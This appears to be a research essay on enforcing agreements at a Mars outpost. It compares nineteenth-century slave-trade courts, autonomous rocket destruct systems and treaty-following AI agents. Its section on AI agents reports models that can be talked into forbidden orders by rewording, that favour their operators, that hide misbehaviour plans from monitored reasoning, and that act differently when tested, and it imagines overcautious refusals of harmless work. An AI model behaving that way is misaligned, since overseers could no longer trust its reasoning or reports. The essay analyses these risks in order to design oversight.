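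The British judges at Freetown repeatedly urged London to negotiate an "equipment clause", which would let them condemn a ship that was fitted out for the slave trade but had not yet taken anybody on board. The Netherlands agreed readily, Spain in 1835 and Portugal in 1842. Under the clause, judges looked for evidence that an officer could see in the hold, such as chains and manacles, planks for a slave deck, or far more food and water than the crew needed. They could now condemn a ship without anyone catching the captain in the act or proving his intent.

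The clause greatly widened the courts' reach. Of the 61 ships in the 1839 report, only 18 had slaves on board when captured. Over the whole period the courts condemned at least 225 empty ships. Martinez calculates that these ships, at the usual 400 captives each, could have carried another 90,000 people, though traders may have put some of those people on other ships.

Traders adapted by changing flags. After Spain accepted the clause, fewer slave ships sailed under the Spanish flag and many more under the Portuguese, which the clause did not yet cover. Of the 37 ships that came before the British-Spanish court at Freetown in 1839, 30 had Portuguese papers and only two had Spanish ones. The judges treated them as Spanish anyway, based on where the owner lived and traded. The clause had made intent easier to judge, and much of the argument moved to nationality.

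Brazil's legislature never ratified an equipment clause. In 1839 the British judges at Rio and Freetown began to condemn empty Brazilian ships anyway, under a new reading of the old treaty. The Brazilian judges objected, and Martinez thinks they probably had the better legal argument. Human enforcers had in effect amended the agreement without Brazil's consent.

The same approach would suit the ban on sending unsterilized probes to Europa. An agreement could forbid anyone to fuel a rocket before an inspector has sealed a sterilized probe inside it. An inspector can check the seal and the fuel tank, and conditions like these are also easier to program into a machine.

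### How long the news took

The 1839 report is dated 31 December, and the Foreign Office in London received it 261 days later, on 17 September 1840. The report may have waited weeks or months in Freetown for copying or for a ship, so the 261 days should not be read as the sailing time. News could also be slow in the other direction. Britain and Spain signed the treaty with the equipment clause on 28 June 1835, and Spanish officials in Havana still had not heard of it 196 days later, on 10 January 1836. Spain had resisted the clause for years and may not have hurried to announce the treaty.

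The courts could work at this pace because the judges did not need permission to decide a case. London reviewed their decisions afterwards and told them how to rule in future. In one case, a British warship captured the *Maria da Gloria* with more than 400 captives on board. The court at Rio refused the case because the ship was Portuguese, not Brazilian, so a British crew sailed it back across the Atlantic to Freetown. The judges there found that the navy had seized it south of the equator, where Portugal's treaty arguably still allowed the trade. In the spring of 1834 they let the ship leave with its captives.

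The Portuguese seats were vacant, so the British judges sat alone and could have condemned the ship unopposed. They followed the treaty instead and wrote to London about their distress. About six months later, the foreign secretary, Viscount Palmerston, told the judges at Rio that they had been wrong, because the owner lived in Rio, which made the ship Brazilian. His letter could guide later cases, but it did not help the people on board.

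A popular rule of thumb is that empires have held together with up to about three months of communication delay, roughly the length of a voyage from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. The research organization Forethought credits this observation to Kevin Kohler in a footnote to an essay on governing space, and adds that it is unclear how quickly cohesion weakens with longer delays.

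The mixed courts don't refute this, because a treaty court is not an empire and the two delays above are not travel times, but they do show that officials could run a joint institution for decades while some of their letters took six to nine months to have any effect. Delay alone also doesn't explain which empires lasted. Portugal lost Brazil in the 1820s, while Spain still held Cuba in the 1860s, though both colonies were across an ocean from their rulers. Three months is therefore better read as a delay that some empires survived than as a limit.

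For Mars, the three-month figure also merges two delays, the time to send orders and the time to send force. In 1839 these were about the same, because a letter and a warship crossed the ocean at much the same speed. The Space Review compares the signal delay to Mars with empires that "ruled by dispatch and delay", but it considers only the letters. By that measure Mars is far closer to Earth than Freetown was to London, even during a solar conjunction. If three months were a real limit, orders would reach Mars well within it, but a ship would usually need at least six months.

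### A local court that went too far

Before the mixed courts existed, Britain tried to stop the slave trade on its own. In 1807 it banned its subjects from taking part and set up a vice-admiralty court, a colonial court for maritime cases, at Freetown. *The Court of Vice Admiralty at Sierra Leone* (Helfman, 2006) describes how the court's chief judge, Robert Thorpe, extended the ban to other nations from 1808.

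Thorpe was a committed abolitionist with no experience of admiralty law and only vague instructions. In 1812 he asked London how to treat ships under foreign flags. Sir William Scott, the judge in London who would hear appeals from Freetown, declined to advise him, writing that Thorpe would have to "find his own way" and that the appeal court would correct his mistakes. Thorpe concluded that the navy could seize any slave ship that no treaty with Britain protected, which at the time meant almost all except some Portuguese ones. He had some support from an 1810 decision in which a London appeal court upheld the seizure of an American slave ship, the *Amedie*. The captors also had a financial motive, because the government paid them £40 for each man they freed, £30 for each woman and £10 for each child.

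Correcting errors by appeal worked badly at this distance. The *Juan* left Havana for Africa in January 1813, and its owner did not learn of its capture until November. Owners had a year and a day to appeal, but an agent for the Havana shipowners complained that in many cases the deadline had passed before an owner knew he had lost a ship. By then the court had condemned more than 200 Spanish ships. The agent had a motive to exaggerate, but in October 1815 a senior lawyer told the British government that no English court had ever recognized a right to seize genuinely Spanish slave ships.

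The case of *Le Louis* settled the law. A British vessel captured this French slave ship near Cape Mesurado in 1816, and the Freetown court condemned it. The owners appealed, and on 15 December 1817 Scott reversed the decision. He ruled that in peacetime no state may stop and search another's ships on the high seas without that state's consent, however good its purpose. Britain had begun that year to sign treaties that gave this consent.

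The reversal of *Le Louis* took less than two years, but Thorpe's wider practice lasted nearly eight. Compensation took longer. Britain paid Spain £400,000 under their 1817 treaty, and in 1824 a commission in London was still awarding compensation for Portuguese ships that British cruisers had illegally captured during a war that had ended nine years earlier. The people who benefited were slave traders, and Thorpe's purpose was better than theirs, but his court shows the risk of giving a local enforcer vague rules, a reward for each seizure and a promise to fix mistakes later. Under the mixed courts, captors still received prize money, but the rules were clearer and, when all the seats were filled, the bench included a judge from the other country.

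### Outsiders, reluctant partners and the return to British courts

The treaties against the slave trade bound only the states that signed them. France let British warships search its ships between 1831 and 1845, but insisted on trying them in its own courts. The United States did not join until 1862. In 1839 the judges at Freetown turned away 12 ships, 11 with American papers and one with Russian, although Macaulay and Doherty were sure that all 12 were engaged in the slave trade. One of them, the *Mary Cushing*, kept its American papers until it took slaves on board. The navy then caught it under the name *Sete de Avril*, and the court condemned it.

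A mining company that disliked an agreement on ice could do the same by registering its next outpost in a country that had not signed it.

Even the states that signed the treaties often did little to enforce them. Port officials in Havana cleared ships that were obviously fitted out for slaving. In 1836, more than 15 years after Spain's ban took effect, a Havana newspaper ran an advertisement for newly imported Africans. In Cuba and Brazil, people freed by the courts often spent years in forced apprenticeships that differed little from slavery. Only the roughly 65,000 freed by the courts at Freetown, under a British governor, could generally rely on the verdict being honored.

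Between 1830 and 1845, an average of 19% of known slave voyages ended in a mixed court. Martinez warns that this figure is probably too high, because the list of known voyages draws partly on court records. Even at those odds, a trader would profit on average unless a seizure cost him more than about four times what a successful voyage earned, so it is not surprising that the courts alone did not end the trade.

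From 1839 Britain went back to acting alone. When Portugal refused a stronger treaty, Parliament authorized British courts to condemn Portuguese slave ships, and three years later Portugal signed. When Brazil let its treaty lapse in 1845, Parliament did the same for Brazilian ships. Cases moved from the mixed courts to British vice-admiralty courts. The court on St Helena heard 33 cases in the first half of 1848, 19 of them Brazilian. In 1850 British warships began to attack slave ships inside Brazilian harbours. Brazil was in no position to fight a war, and public opinion there had also been turning against the trade. Brazil passed a new ban that September and enforced it on land. The number of enslaved people brought to Brazil fell from more than 30,000 in 1850 to none in 1853.

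Martinez concludes that neither law nor force would have been enough alone. Brazil's case supports this, and it also shows that enforcement was most effective at landing places and markets, which a government could monitor on its own territory, whereas eight ships were too few to patrol an ocean. For an outpost, the nearest equivalent is whatever it can't do without, such as spare parts from Earth or access to a shared landing pad.

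### What human delegates could do on Mars

Much of the procedure would work at an outpost. Each side could name a resident judge, the judges could decide on written evidence and meter readings, and their ruling could take effect without Earth's approval. A court that takes a few weeks is quick enough for disputes over an ice quota or a banned plant, but too slow to stop a spacecraft an hour from a collision. People at the outpost can therefore replace a machine when a case can wait a few weeks, even if a ship from Earth would arrive too late.

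Delegates on Mars would also get better guidance than their predecessors did before the telegraph, because they could ask a lawyer on Earth before acting and have an answer the same day, except during a conjunction. In 1840 a naval captain, Joseph Denman, landed at Gallinas on the African coast and, with the local chief's agreement, burned the storehouses of Spanish slave traders. The British government promoted him. Then a new foreign secretary announced that such raids were illegal, so officers stopped making them and the trade resumed. One of the traders sued Denman for £180,000, and Denman did not win the case until 1848.

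Finding honest judges may be harder. Britain paid its first judge at Freetown £3,000 a year, £1,000 more than the governor, and could recruit from the whole country. An outpost might have a few dozen residents, nearly all employed by the companies in dispute.

A bigger difference is that the navy could arrive unannounced. A slave trader never knew which stretch of coast a warship was patrolling, so he had to hide his equipment constantly. A cheater on Mars would have months to hide the evidence before a ship from Earth arrived. Only inspectors already living on Mars could make surprise visits, and only if the companies and their governments had agreed to waive the advance notice that the Outer Space Treaty requires.

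The judges also had the protection of states. In Rio, a man who argued cases for the British captors quit after receiving a death threat. In Rio and Havana, armed men from the shore tried to seize back captives from ships awaiting judgment. The courts survived because local authorities protected them, if grudgingly, and because a powerful navy was never very far away. A judge on Mars would have no such protection within reach, and might depend on the losing company for air and water.

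## Turning an agreement into rules a machine can apply

A sealed controller does not need air or water, so the losing company could not threaten to cut them off as it could with a resident judge, though it could still cut the controller's power. But a judge can work out what an agreement means for a case nobody foresaw. A machine's designers have to build in that ability or find a substitute for it.

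One substitute is to translate the agreement into fixed numbers, such as the 500 tonnes and 200 metres in the ice agreement, before the machine starts work. The alternative is to give the text to an AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out tasks by itself, and let it interpret the words as cases come up. Lawyers face a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. A rule takes more effort in advance, when somebody has to choose the number, while a standard takes more effort later, when somebody has to decide whether the driver took enough care.

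### How a safety system destroys a straying rocket

Fixed rules already control explosives on rockets. A rocket that veers off course can come down on a town, so for decades an officer on the ground tracked each launch and sent a radio command to destroy the rocket if it strayed. An autonomous flight safety system (or autonomous flight termination system) gives this job to an onboard computer, which acts without human approval. According to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*, the US Air Force first relied on one as the main destruct system on 19 February 2017, for a SpaceX Falcon 9 launched from Florida.

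NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)*, a set of slides from 2019, describes a control unit that weighs less than three pounds and draws about seven watts. The unit needs to know where the rocket is. GPS receivers supply the position, and inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, from which a computer can work out the path without any outside signal. Up to five sensors or combinations of sensors can feed one unit, so it still has data if a receiver breaks. (Mars has no GPS satellites, so a copy of the system there would need radio beacons or better inertial sensors.)

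Redundant processors compare the measurements with rules that engineers loaded before launch. A boundary rule ends the flight if the rocket crosses a line on the map. For a fast rocket that is often too late, because it keeps going after its engines stop. Engineers therefore also draw boundaries for the predicted impact point, the place where the rocket would hit the ground if its thrust ended now. Ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, a rocket at height *h* that is climbing at speed *u* and moving horizontally at speed *v* would land after

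*t* = (*u* + √(*u*² + 2*gh*))/*g*

seconds, at a distance of *vt*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of 50 kilometres, climbing at 1 kilometre per second and moving horizontally at 1.5, the rocket would land after 246 seconds, about 370 kilometres away.

Cherry and Russett, in *Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS) Operational Release (OR) Comparison*, recommend the third release of the US government's flight safety software, which can refine this estimate by correcting the impact point for air drag region by region. It can also handle moving boundaries, and it has a "green time" rule that limits how long a rocket may fly without valid tracking data. If valid data does not return before the rocket could have reached a protected area, the system has to end the flight.

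When the rocket breaks a rule, the unit sends an electrical signal that shuts down the engines or sets off explosive charges. The designers have to decide how many units must agree before that happens. Suppose each unit fails to fire in one emergency in 1,000 and fires by mistake on one normal flight in 1,000, and that the units fail independently.

| Arrangement | Fails to fire when it should | Fires when it should not |
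|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two units, either can fire | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Two units, both must agree | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three units, two must agree | about 1 in 330,000 | about 1 in 330,000 |

When a rocket is heading for a city, failing to fire is the worse mistake, which is a reason to let either of two units fire alone. When the units control a crew's water supply, closing the valve by mistake may be worse, so the valve should close only if both units agree. Three units that decide by majority make both kinds of error far less often than one unit, but this takes more hardware. Voting doesn't help if all the units share a fault. Cherry and Russett's first reason for choosing the third release is that it corrects errors in the first two, and units all running one of those earlier releases would have shared its errors.

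NASA requires 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence. To prove that by testing alone, engineers would need 2,995 successful trials in a row, because a system that worked only 99.9% of the time would pass that many trials in just under 5% of cases. Engineers can't fly 2,995 test rockets, but a laboratory can feed thousands of simulated flights to a control unit. It could also feed a year of simulated meter readings to the control unit for an ice pump.

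### What three to five seconds buy

NASA estimates that removing the human officer saves three to five seconds. An officer has to notice the problem, decide and press the button while the rocket keeps accelerating, so the safety office must draw the boundary tightly enough to allow for the delay. If the rocket in the example turned and accelerated sideways at 20 metres per second every second, its impact point would move sideways by almost 5 kilometres each second. Saving three to five seconds would therefore let the impact point move roughly 15 to 24 kilometres farther before the system has to destroy the rocket.

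The extra room keeps sound rockets from being destroyed. Bob Cabana, then director of NASA's Kennedy Space Center, told Spaceflight Now that an officer might destroy a rocket near the edge of its corridor that is already steering back toward the middle. A computer can repeat its check fast enough to detect the correction. Cabana concluded that an automated system, "if done correctly", is safer than one with a human in the loop.

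A local enforcer at Mars would avoid the delays from the signal's round trip to Earth and the officer's reaction time. This matters most for a fast breach, such as a deliberate collision.

### Who writes and certifies the rules

The launch company does not write its own safety rules. When the Air Force introduced the system, Howard Schindzielorz, chief engineer of the wing that ran the Florida range, said that his side still developed the rules for each mission and that technicians loaded them into the rocket as data files. This shifted the work "to the front-end of the launch process", as one would expect when rules replace judgment. The government owns the core software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches, and people still decide whether the weather and the range are clear for launch.

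The safety office at Vandenberg, the main launch base on the US west coast, publishes a certification roadmap and a list of test cases for validating each mission's data file. NASA also describes flights in "shadow mode", in which the system runs on a real rocket without the power to destroy it. By mid-2019, Rocket Lab had flown four Electron rockets this way and planned one more before giving the system control. An enforcer on Mars could also spend its first year in shadow mode, showing both ice companies which valves it would have closed.

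Since 1 October 2025, users of the two main US ranges have had to use such a system, as the U.S. Space Force confirms on its compliance page. Existing test programs are an exception, and the ranges will keep supporting destruct commands from the ground for them until 1 October 2030, according to a memo quoted by Defense Daily. After that, anyone who needs a human-operated system will have to supply an acceptable one.

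Launches from these ranges now ordinarily use automated enforcement with explosives. This works partly because one government controls the ranges and can refuse a launch. The ice companies answer to two governments, and neither would accept a data file written by the other's engineers. The governments would need a joint body to write and test the ruleset. A file on Mars might also have to work for years between updates, whereas a range can write a new file for every launch, and each has to work only for the minutes of one flight.

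### A slow explosion and a wrong tick box

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket for the first time on its giant Super Heavy booster. In a letter to the company, the FAA (2023) described how the rocket left its expected path and the onboard system issued a destruct command. Starship broke up only "after an unexpected delay". Foust (2023), in *Starship after the dust settles*, reported Elon Musk's estimate that the delay was about 40 seconds, at least eight times as long as the three to five seconds gained by removing the officer. (Foust's article has controllers sending the command, but the FAA's letter is clear that it came from the rocket.)

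Although the rules had worked, the explosives had not. According to Aerospace America, destruct charges normally open a hole between the fuel and the oxidizer, which should cause an almost instant explosion. Musk said that Starship needed more detonation cord to break up its tanks, particularly at high altitude. The accident investigation produced 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the safety system. SpaceX later announced that it had "enhanced and re-qualified" the system, according to MyRGV, a local news site. On the second flight, the system fired again after all six upper-stage engines had shut down.

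A controller on Mars could fail in the same way if it correctly detected a breach and sent the right signal to a valve that had frozen open. Tests of the ruleset would not reveal this, so somebody also has to test the valve at full pressure and in Martian cold.

Rocket Lab lost its first Electron on 25 May 2017, before it had an autonomous system. Four minutes into the flight, with the rocket 224 kilometres up, a contractor's ground tracking equipment began producing corrupted position data. In Spaceflight Now's *Rocket Lab finishes test flight inquiry, plans second launch later this year* (2017), the company's chief executive, Peter Beck, said the rocket disappeared from the safety officers' screens, "so they had no other option than to terminate the vehicle". An officer sent the command and the engine stopped.

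The rocket was sound and on course. The contractor had not switched on forward error correction, which uses extra bits sent with the data to repair errors. Beck blamed "an incorrect tick box" in a company statement that SpaceNews published. Rocket Lab's own receivers did not lose the data during the flight, and the fault disappeared when its engineers replayed the recorded signal through correctly configured equipment.

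A human made the final decision here, but this did not prevent the loss, because the officer had the same bad data a machine would have had and a strict procedure for lost data. A computer on the rocket reading its own sensors would not have depended on the contractor's equipment, though it could still have failed because of a bad setting of its own. The loss therefore supports using independent measurements more than it supports relying on either humans or machines. If the ice companies' controller stops receiving data from one meter, it should check a second meter from another manufacturer, or the pump's power consumption, before it treats the missing data as a breach.

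Onboard systems can also end flights that seem to be going well. On its 176th flight, a small test rocket called Xodiac stayed within its planned limits but detected an anomaly and terminated its own flight, according to Astrobotic's *Xodiac’s 176th Flight Update*. It fell onto its launch pad and was lost. Astrobotic had not yet established the cause, so the termination may have been a false alarm or a correct response to a real fault.

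### An AI agent that reads the treaty

Some clauses can't be reduced to numerical limits, such as a duty to consult "in good faith" or one that depends on the Outer Space Treaty's phrase "potentially harmful interference." For these, some legal scholars would prefer a machine that interprets the text.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe AI agents that refuse illegal orders and also refuse to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. The argument for such agents is that an AI does not fear prison or disgrace, so the threats that keep human officials within the law do not work on it. If its designers make it refuse to break the law, there is less need to punish anybody later. The case is strongest for governments, which are hard to sue. The workshop's participants disagreed about whether ordinary liability would be enough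 for private companies.

Maas and Olasunkanmi carry the idea over to international agreements in *Treaty-Following AI*. States would designate a particular treaty, and each state's agents would carry out its instructions loyally unless that meant breaching the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that an agent could check each goal or action before accepting it, by writing out its reasoning:

1. It looks for treaty provisions that the goal or the planned steps might breach.
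2. It works through the plausible readings of each provision.
3. If the text is unclear, it may consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty, and rank the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with a level of acceptable legal risk, which the treaty or the arbitral body could set.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for a lawful way to reach the goal. Otherwise it goes ahead.

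A full legal analysis of every small action would take too much computing, so agents might make quick judgments on routine matters, reuse reasoning from similar cases, or ask a specialized legal agent.

The agent interprets the treaty first, but its interpretation does not have to be final. It could apply the general rules of interpretation in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The states could instead write special rules of interpretation into their agreement and set up a court or arbitral body to settle disputes. For the ice companies, that body could consist of resident judges, or of lawyers on Earth who send their rulings by radio.

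Unlike a local enforcer, such an agent restrains only the party that operates it. If the Luxembourg company's agent ran its pump, it would refuse to pump the 501st tonne, and the American company would not need to close anybody's valve. One of Maas and Olasunkanmi's main arguments for such agents is that they need less intrusive inspection. But this works only if the pump cannot be operated without the agent. They note that a state could evade the treaty by sending a forbidden task to agents in another department, and on Mars a crew member might bypass the agent by working the pump with a wrench. The American company would also need proof that the agent its neighbour demonstrated is the one controlling the pump.

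The proposal also covers only agents deployed by states, not private ones. Extending it to a mining company would therefore take an extra step, perhaps a licence condition in which the company's government requires it to use an agent of the kind proposed.

### Doubts about the agent's reading

Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that slight changes in the wording of a request can change a model's answer, so a company might rephrase a forbidden order until its agent accepts it. Models also tend to give users the answers they want. An agent might therefore choose a strained reading of the treaty, or assume unlikely facts, to suit its operator. Two agents could then read the same clause in opposite ways, each in favour of its own side.

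The written reasoning may not reveal this. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The models could describe the correct method for finding these rules and gave plausible answers. But when Deeks and Hollis pressed them on how they had reached those answers, it turned out that they had drawn on a general search of the literature instead of using the method, and had included unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit groups. In other experiments, researchers penalized models for openly planning misbehaviour in their reasoning, and the models learned to leave the plans out. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, which would make any demonstration for the neighbours less convincing.

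Maas and Olasunkanmi offer a practical reply to the problem of hidden reasoning. Nobody can read a human judge's mind either, but people trust judges who decide similar cases consistently and ignore improper influences. The parties could likewise test the agents on as many disputes as they like until everyone accepts the answers. This is reasonable, but the parties can test only the disputes they think of, and they chose an agent over fixed rules to handle disputes they didn't foresee.

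### How well models apply legal rules

Models have improved quickly at legal tasks. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading set of legal reasoning tests. On law school exams, GPT-3.5 got at most a B in 2022, and OpenAI's o3 got several A+ grades in 2025. Researchers also anonymously submitted AI-written arguments to the 2025 Jessup competition, in which students argue an invented case before a mock international court. The arguments received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, although the judges found their organization better than their reasoning.

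These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the ones available at the end of 2026 are stronger. But high exam marks are weak evidence that a model would make a good enforcer, because an exam supplies the facts that parties to a real dispute would argue about and might falsify. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that test questions can leak into a model's training data, that many legal answers can't be marked objectively, and that a score in one jurisdiction may not carry over to another. Scores may not carry over to disputes about ice mining on Mars either, since no jurisdiction has case law on it.

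Other tests compare models with people. In a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, GPT-4o followed precedent closely and ignored sympathetic descriptions of the defendant. It resembled law students more than professional judges, who did respond to the descriptions. An enforcer like this could apply a quota to the letter even during an emergency, though its resistance to sympathy may be appealing. In another study, human jurors and language models based their judgments of carelessness mostly on how common a precaution was, and gave less weight to its cost and benefits. An outpost with two companies has hardly any common practice to go by.

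An agent also has to be reliable over many decisions. A rocket's safety system has to work for only a few minutes. An agent that judged ten requests a day and got 99.9% of them right would still make three or four mistakes a year. A more useful test would give an agent the actual ice agreement and thousands of invented disputes, with some facts falsified and each request worded in several ways. It would measure how often the agent's answer changed when only the wording did.

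### "No harmful interference", worked both ways

Suppose the ice agreement contains the clause "no harmful interference with another operator's site". The two outposts are 4 kilometres apart. For a machine that applies fixed rules, the drafters might turn the clause into an exclusion radius and a dust limit, since dust covers solar panels and wears out seals:

- Without permission, neither company may send people, vehicles or landing craft within 1 kilometre of the other's site.
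- Neither company may deposit more than 1 gram of dust per square metre on the other's site in a day.

A Luxembourg drone breaks down 900 metres from the American site, behind a ridge. A rover could fetch it in ten minutes without anybody noticing, but the rule about the radius forbids the trip. The following week, the Luxembourg company switches on a transmitter 3 kilometres from the American site, which drowns out the radio beacon that guides American cargo ships down. This could cause a crash, but the transmitter breaks neither rule because it is outside the radius and produces no dust.

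The dust limit also has gaps. A company that deposits 0.9 grams per square metre on its neighbour's panels every day stays within the limit, although the total reaches 27 grams per square metre after 30 days. A dust storm could exceed the limit while both companies' machines are idle, and a simple sensor can't identify the source of the dust. A monthly limit would deal with the first problem, and a reference sensor far from both sites would help with the second.

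Enlarging the radius is harder. According to Foust, the US Fish and Wildlife Service found that the 2023 Starship launch created a cloud of pulverized concrete that dropped material up to 10.5 kilometres from the pad. Dust would travel differently in the thin air and weaker gravity of Mars. If the drafters copied that distance anyway, each outpost would lie inside the other's exclusion zone, and both companies would break the rule just by occupying their own outposts.

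The drafters could add a limit on radio power near landing beacons, then rules for vibration or exhaust gases. Each new rule deals with a kind of harm that somebody has already thought of. It also lengthens the ruleset and makes the controller forbid more harmless acts.

Suppose a treaty-following agent runs the Luxembourg outpost, and its designated treaty contains the original clause. When the crew ask it to fetch the drone, it considers whether the trip could harm the American site, finds no likely effect and sends the rover. When they ask it to switch on the transmitter, it checks the frequency against the beacon's, recognizes the danger and refuses. The fixed rules got both cases wrong, but an agent that reasons well gets them right without needing specific rules about drones or radio.

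It can fail in other ways. The crew might describe a dusty landing as an emergency delivery of medicine, and if the agent can't check the crates, it might allow a harmful landing that the dust limit would have stopped. If the parties set the acceptable legal risk very low, the agent might refuse a harmless drive 2 kilometres from the American site, which the radius allows, because of an earlier quarrel about dust.

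| Act by the Luxembourg company | Fixed rules | An agent that reads the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching a drone 900 metres from the American site | Forbid it | Probably allows it |
| Jamming the landing beacon from 3 kilometres away | Allow it | Probably refuses |
| Depositing 0.9 grams of dust every day | Allow it | Depends on whether it adds up the days |
| A dusty landing described as an emergency | Forbid it if the dust exceeds the limit | May allow it if it believes the crew |
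| A drive 2 kilometres away after a quarrel | Allow it | May refuse if its risk limit is low |

With the fixed rules, both companies know the result before they act. Anyone with a map can see that 900 metres is inside the radius and 1,100 metres is outside. To learn an agent's ruling, a company has to run the agent on the case, and a new version of the model may produce a different ruling. Predictability matters more on Mars than on Earth, because a company may have to commit to a site and a landing date years before the cargo arrives.

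### Combining the two

The choice of method should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how long there is to correct it. A fixed rule is better where a breach is quick, the harm is severe and a sensor can measure something close to the harm. One example is a lock on a rocket's fuel line that opens only when a sterilized probe is sealed inside the rocket. Another is the nineteenth-century equipment clause, which let judges condemn a slave ship for carrying shackles. Where a duty is vaguer and there are weeks to correct a mistake, interpretation is better despite being less predictable, especially if people at the outpost can overrule the machine.

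Even a good rule should leave some slack. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that people often resent perfect enforcement of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that legislators may have written some rules assuming nobody would enforce them every time. A controller that closed the valve at 500.01 tonnes would enforce the ice agreement perfectly but probably turn both companies against it. It could instead send a warning at 480 tonnes, slow the pump at 500 and close the valve at 510, with an exception for drinking water. Engineers could still test these fixed thresholds in advance.

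Researchers are also trying to combine the two methods in one machine. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a technique that represents a legal argument as a graph, linking each conclusion to the claims that support it so that a person can check the argument step by step. Researchers have used such graphs to analyze US trade secret law and the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights, and are trying to connect them to language models. Such a graph would make an agent's reading of "harmful interference" easier to dispute, though somebody would still have to check that the factual claims it relied on were true.

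A simpler combination keeps the fixed rules as outer limits and lets the two companies' agents grant exceptions only when both agree. Neither agent alone could close the other company's valve or excuse its own company's breach. In the drone case, the Luxembourg agent would request passage, the American agent would check the route and consent, and the controller would let the rover through for ten minutes.

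## Penalties that are in place before the breach

Once a controller has found a breach, it can penalize the company by taking something valuable that the company has left within its reach, or by stopping a service that the company uses. Neither requires a ship, so the response time no longer includes the force delay. In the earlier example, the penalty for pumping too much ice took 5.2 years to arrive, whereas a penalty already at Mars could take effect within days of the 501st tonne.

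A deposit in a Luxembourg bank would be almost as quick to seize as collateral held on Mars, because a signed order from Mars reaches Earth in minutes. But losing the deposit would not deter an outpost that no longer cares what it owns on Earth. That outpost's bond has to be worth something on Mars, like stored fuel or spare parts.

### Hostages in business

Medieval rulers handed over relatives as hostages to guarantee treaties. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that companies do something similar because courts are slower and less informed than economists and lawyers usually assume. His *Credible Commitments* (1983) distinguishes threats, which are meant to gain an advantage over a rival, from commitments, which make a party's promises believable. A bond is a commitment, and it can benefit the party that deposits it.

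Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) models how free cancellation can lead a buyer to cancel orders worth more than they would cost to finish. Suppose a workshop on Mars makes drill heads to order. It must first spend $10 million on equipment with no other use, and then $20 million on making the heads. By the time production is due to start, the order may be worth anything from nothing to $100 million to the buyer, with every value equally likely. If the buyer can cancel for free, the workshop must recover its equipment costs from the orders that go through, so it has to charge $35.5 million to break even. The buyer then cancels whenever the heads are worth less than $35.5 million to it, even if they are worth more than the $20 million needed to make them.

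Now suppose the buyer deposits $10 million, which the workshop keeps if the buyer cancels. The workshop can lower its price to $30 million. Since cancelling costs $10 million, the buyer goes ahead whenever the heads are worth more than $20 million, which is exactly when they are worth making. The buyer's average profit rises from $20.8 million to $22 million.

Williamson saw that money makes an awkward hostage because the holder wants it too. The holder may provoke a breach or invoke a technicality to keep the deposit, and may exaggerate its losses. Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, describes a rice seller who takes a cash deposit and then has a reason to keep it and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer leaves his eldest son instead, the seller gains nothing by keeping him.

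The American ice company should therefore not receive its neighbour's whole bond, or it will have a reason to tamper with its neighbour's meter. The bounties at Freetown gave naval captors a similar incentive to seize ships. The controller could send the bond to a common fund instead, perhaps for emergency shelters, but then the victim would get no compensation. In the drill example, the workshop would have to charge about $33 million instead of $30 million if somebody else received the deposit. A reasonable compromise is to pay the victim its measured loss and send the rest to the fund.

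### How large the bond must be

Suppose a breach is worth *G* to the company. If it cheats, it forfeits the bond *B* with probability *p*. If it is honest, it still forfeits with probability *q*, because meters and controllers make mistakes. Cheating then yields *G* − *pB* on average, and honesty yields −*qB*. Honesty is at least as good if

−*qB* ≥ *G* − *pB*

Moving the terms with *B* to one side gives *B*(*p* − *q*) ≥ *G*, so for *p* greater than *q*,

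*B* ≥ *G*/(*p* − *q*)

If a breach is worth $10 million to a company, and the company would lose its bond with probability *p* = 0.8 if it breached and *q* = 0.02 if it were honest, the bond must be at least $12.8 million to deter the breach. An honest company loses 2% of that on average, or about $0.26 million. If *p* is no larger than *q*, no bond can deter a breach, because the company is at least as likely to lose the bond by being honest as by breaching.

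| Cheater forfeits (*p*) | Honest company forfeits (*q*) | Smallest bond | Honest company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | $12.8 million | $0.26 million |
| 80% | 20% | $16.7 million | $3.3 million |
| 50% | 2% | $20.8 million | $0.42 million |
| 50% | 30% | $50 million | $15 million |

The bond must be larger if the controller misses many breaches, but the expense to honest companies comes from false alarms. In the last row, an honest company would be foolish to sign, because it expects to lose more than a cheater gains from the breach.

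Tying up the money also has a cost. If the deposit earns five percentage points a year less than the company's other investments, a $12.8 million bond costs the company $640,000 a year. A large mining company can afford that, but a small research outpost may not have $12.8 million to deposit. No affordable bond will deter a party from building a banned weapons plant if it expects the plant to make it too powerful for anyone to punish.

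### Why Earth and Mars need separate ledgers

If the bond is money, some record must show who owns it, and the controller must be able to change that record. Bitcoin keeps such a record without a bank. Thousands of computers hold copies of one list of payments. Some of them, called miners, compete to add the next block of entries, and one succeeds about every ten minutes. If two miners find a block at nearly the same time, the network keeps one and discards the other.

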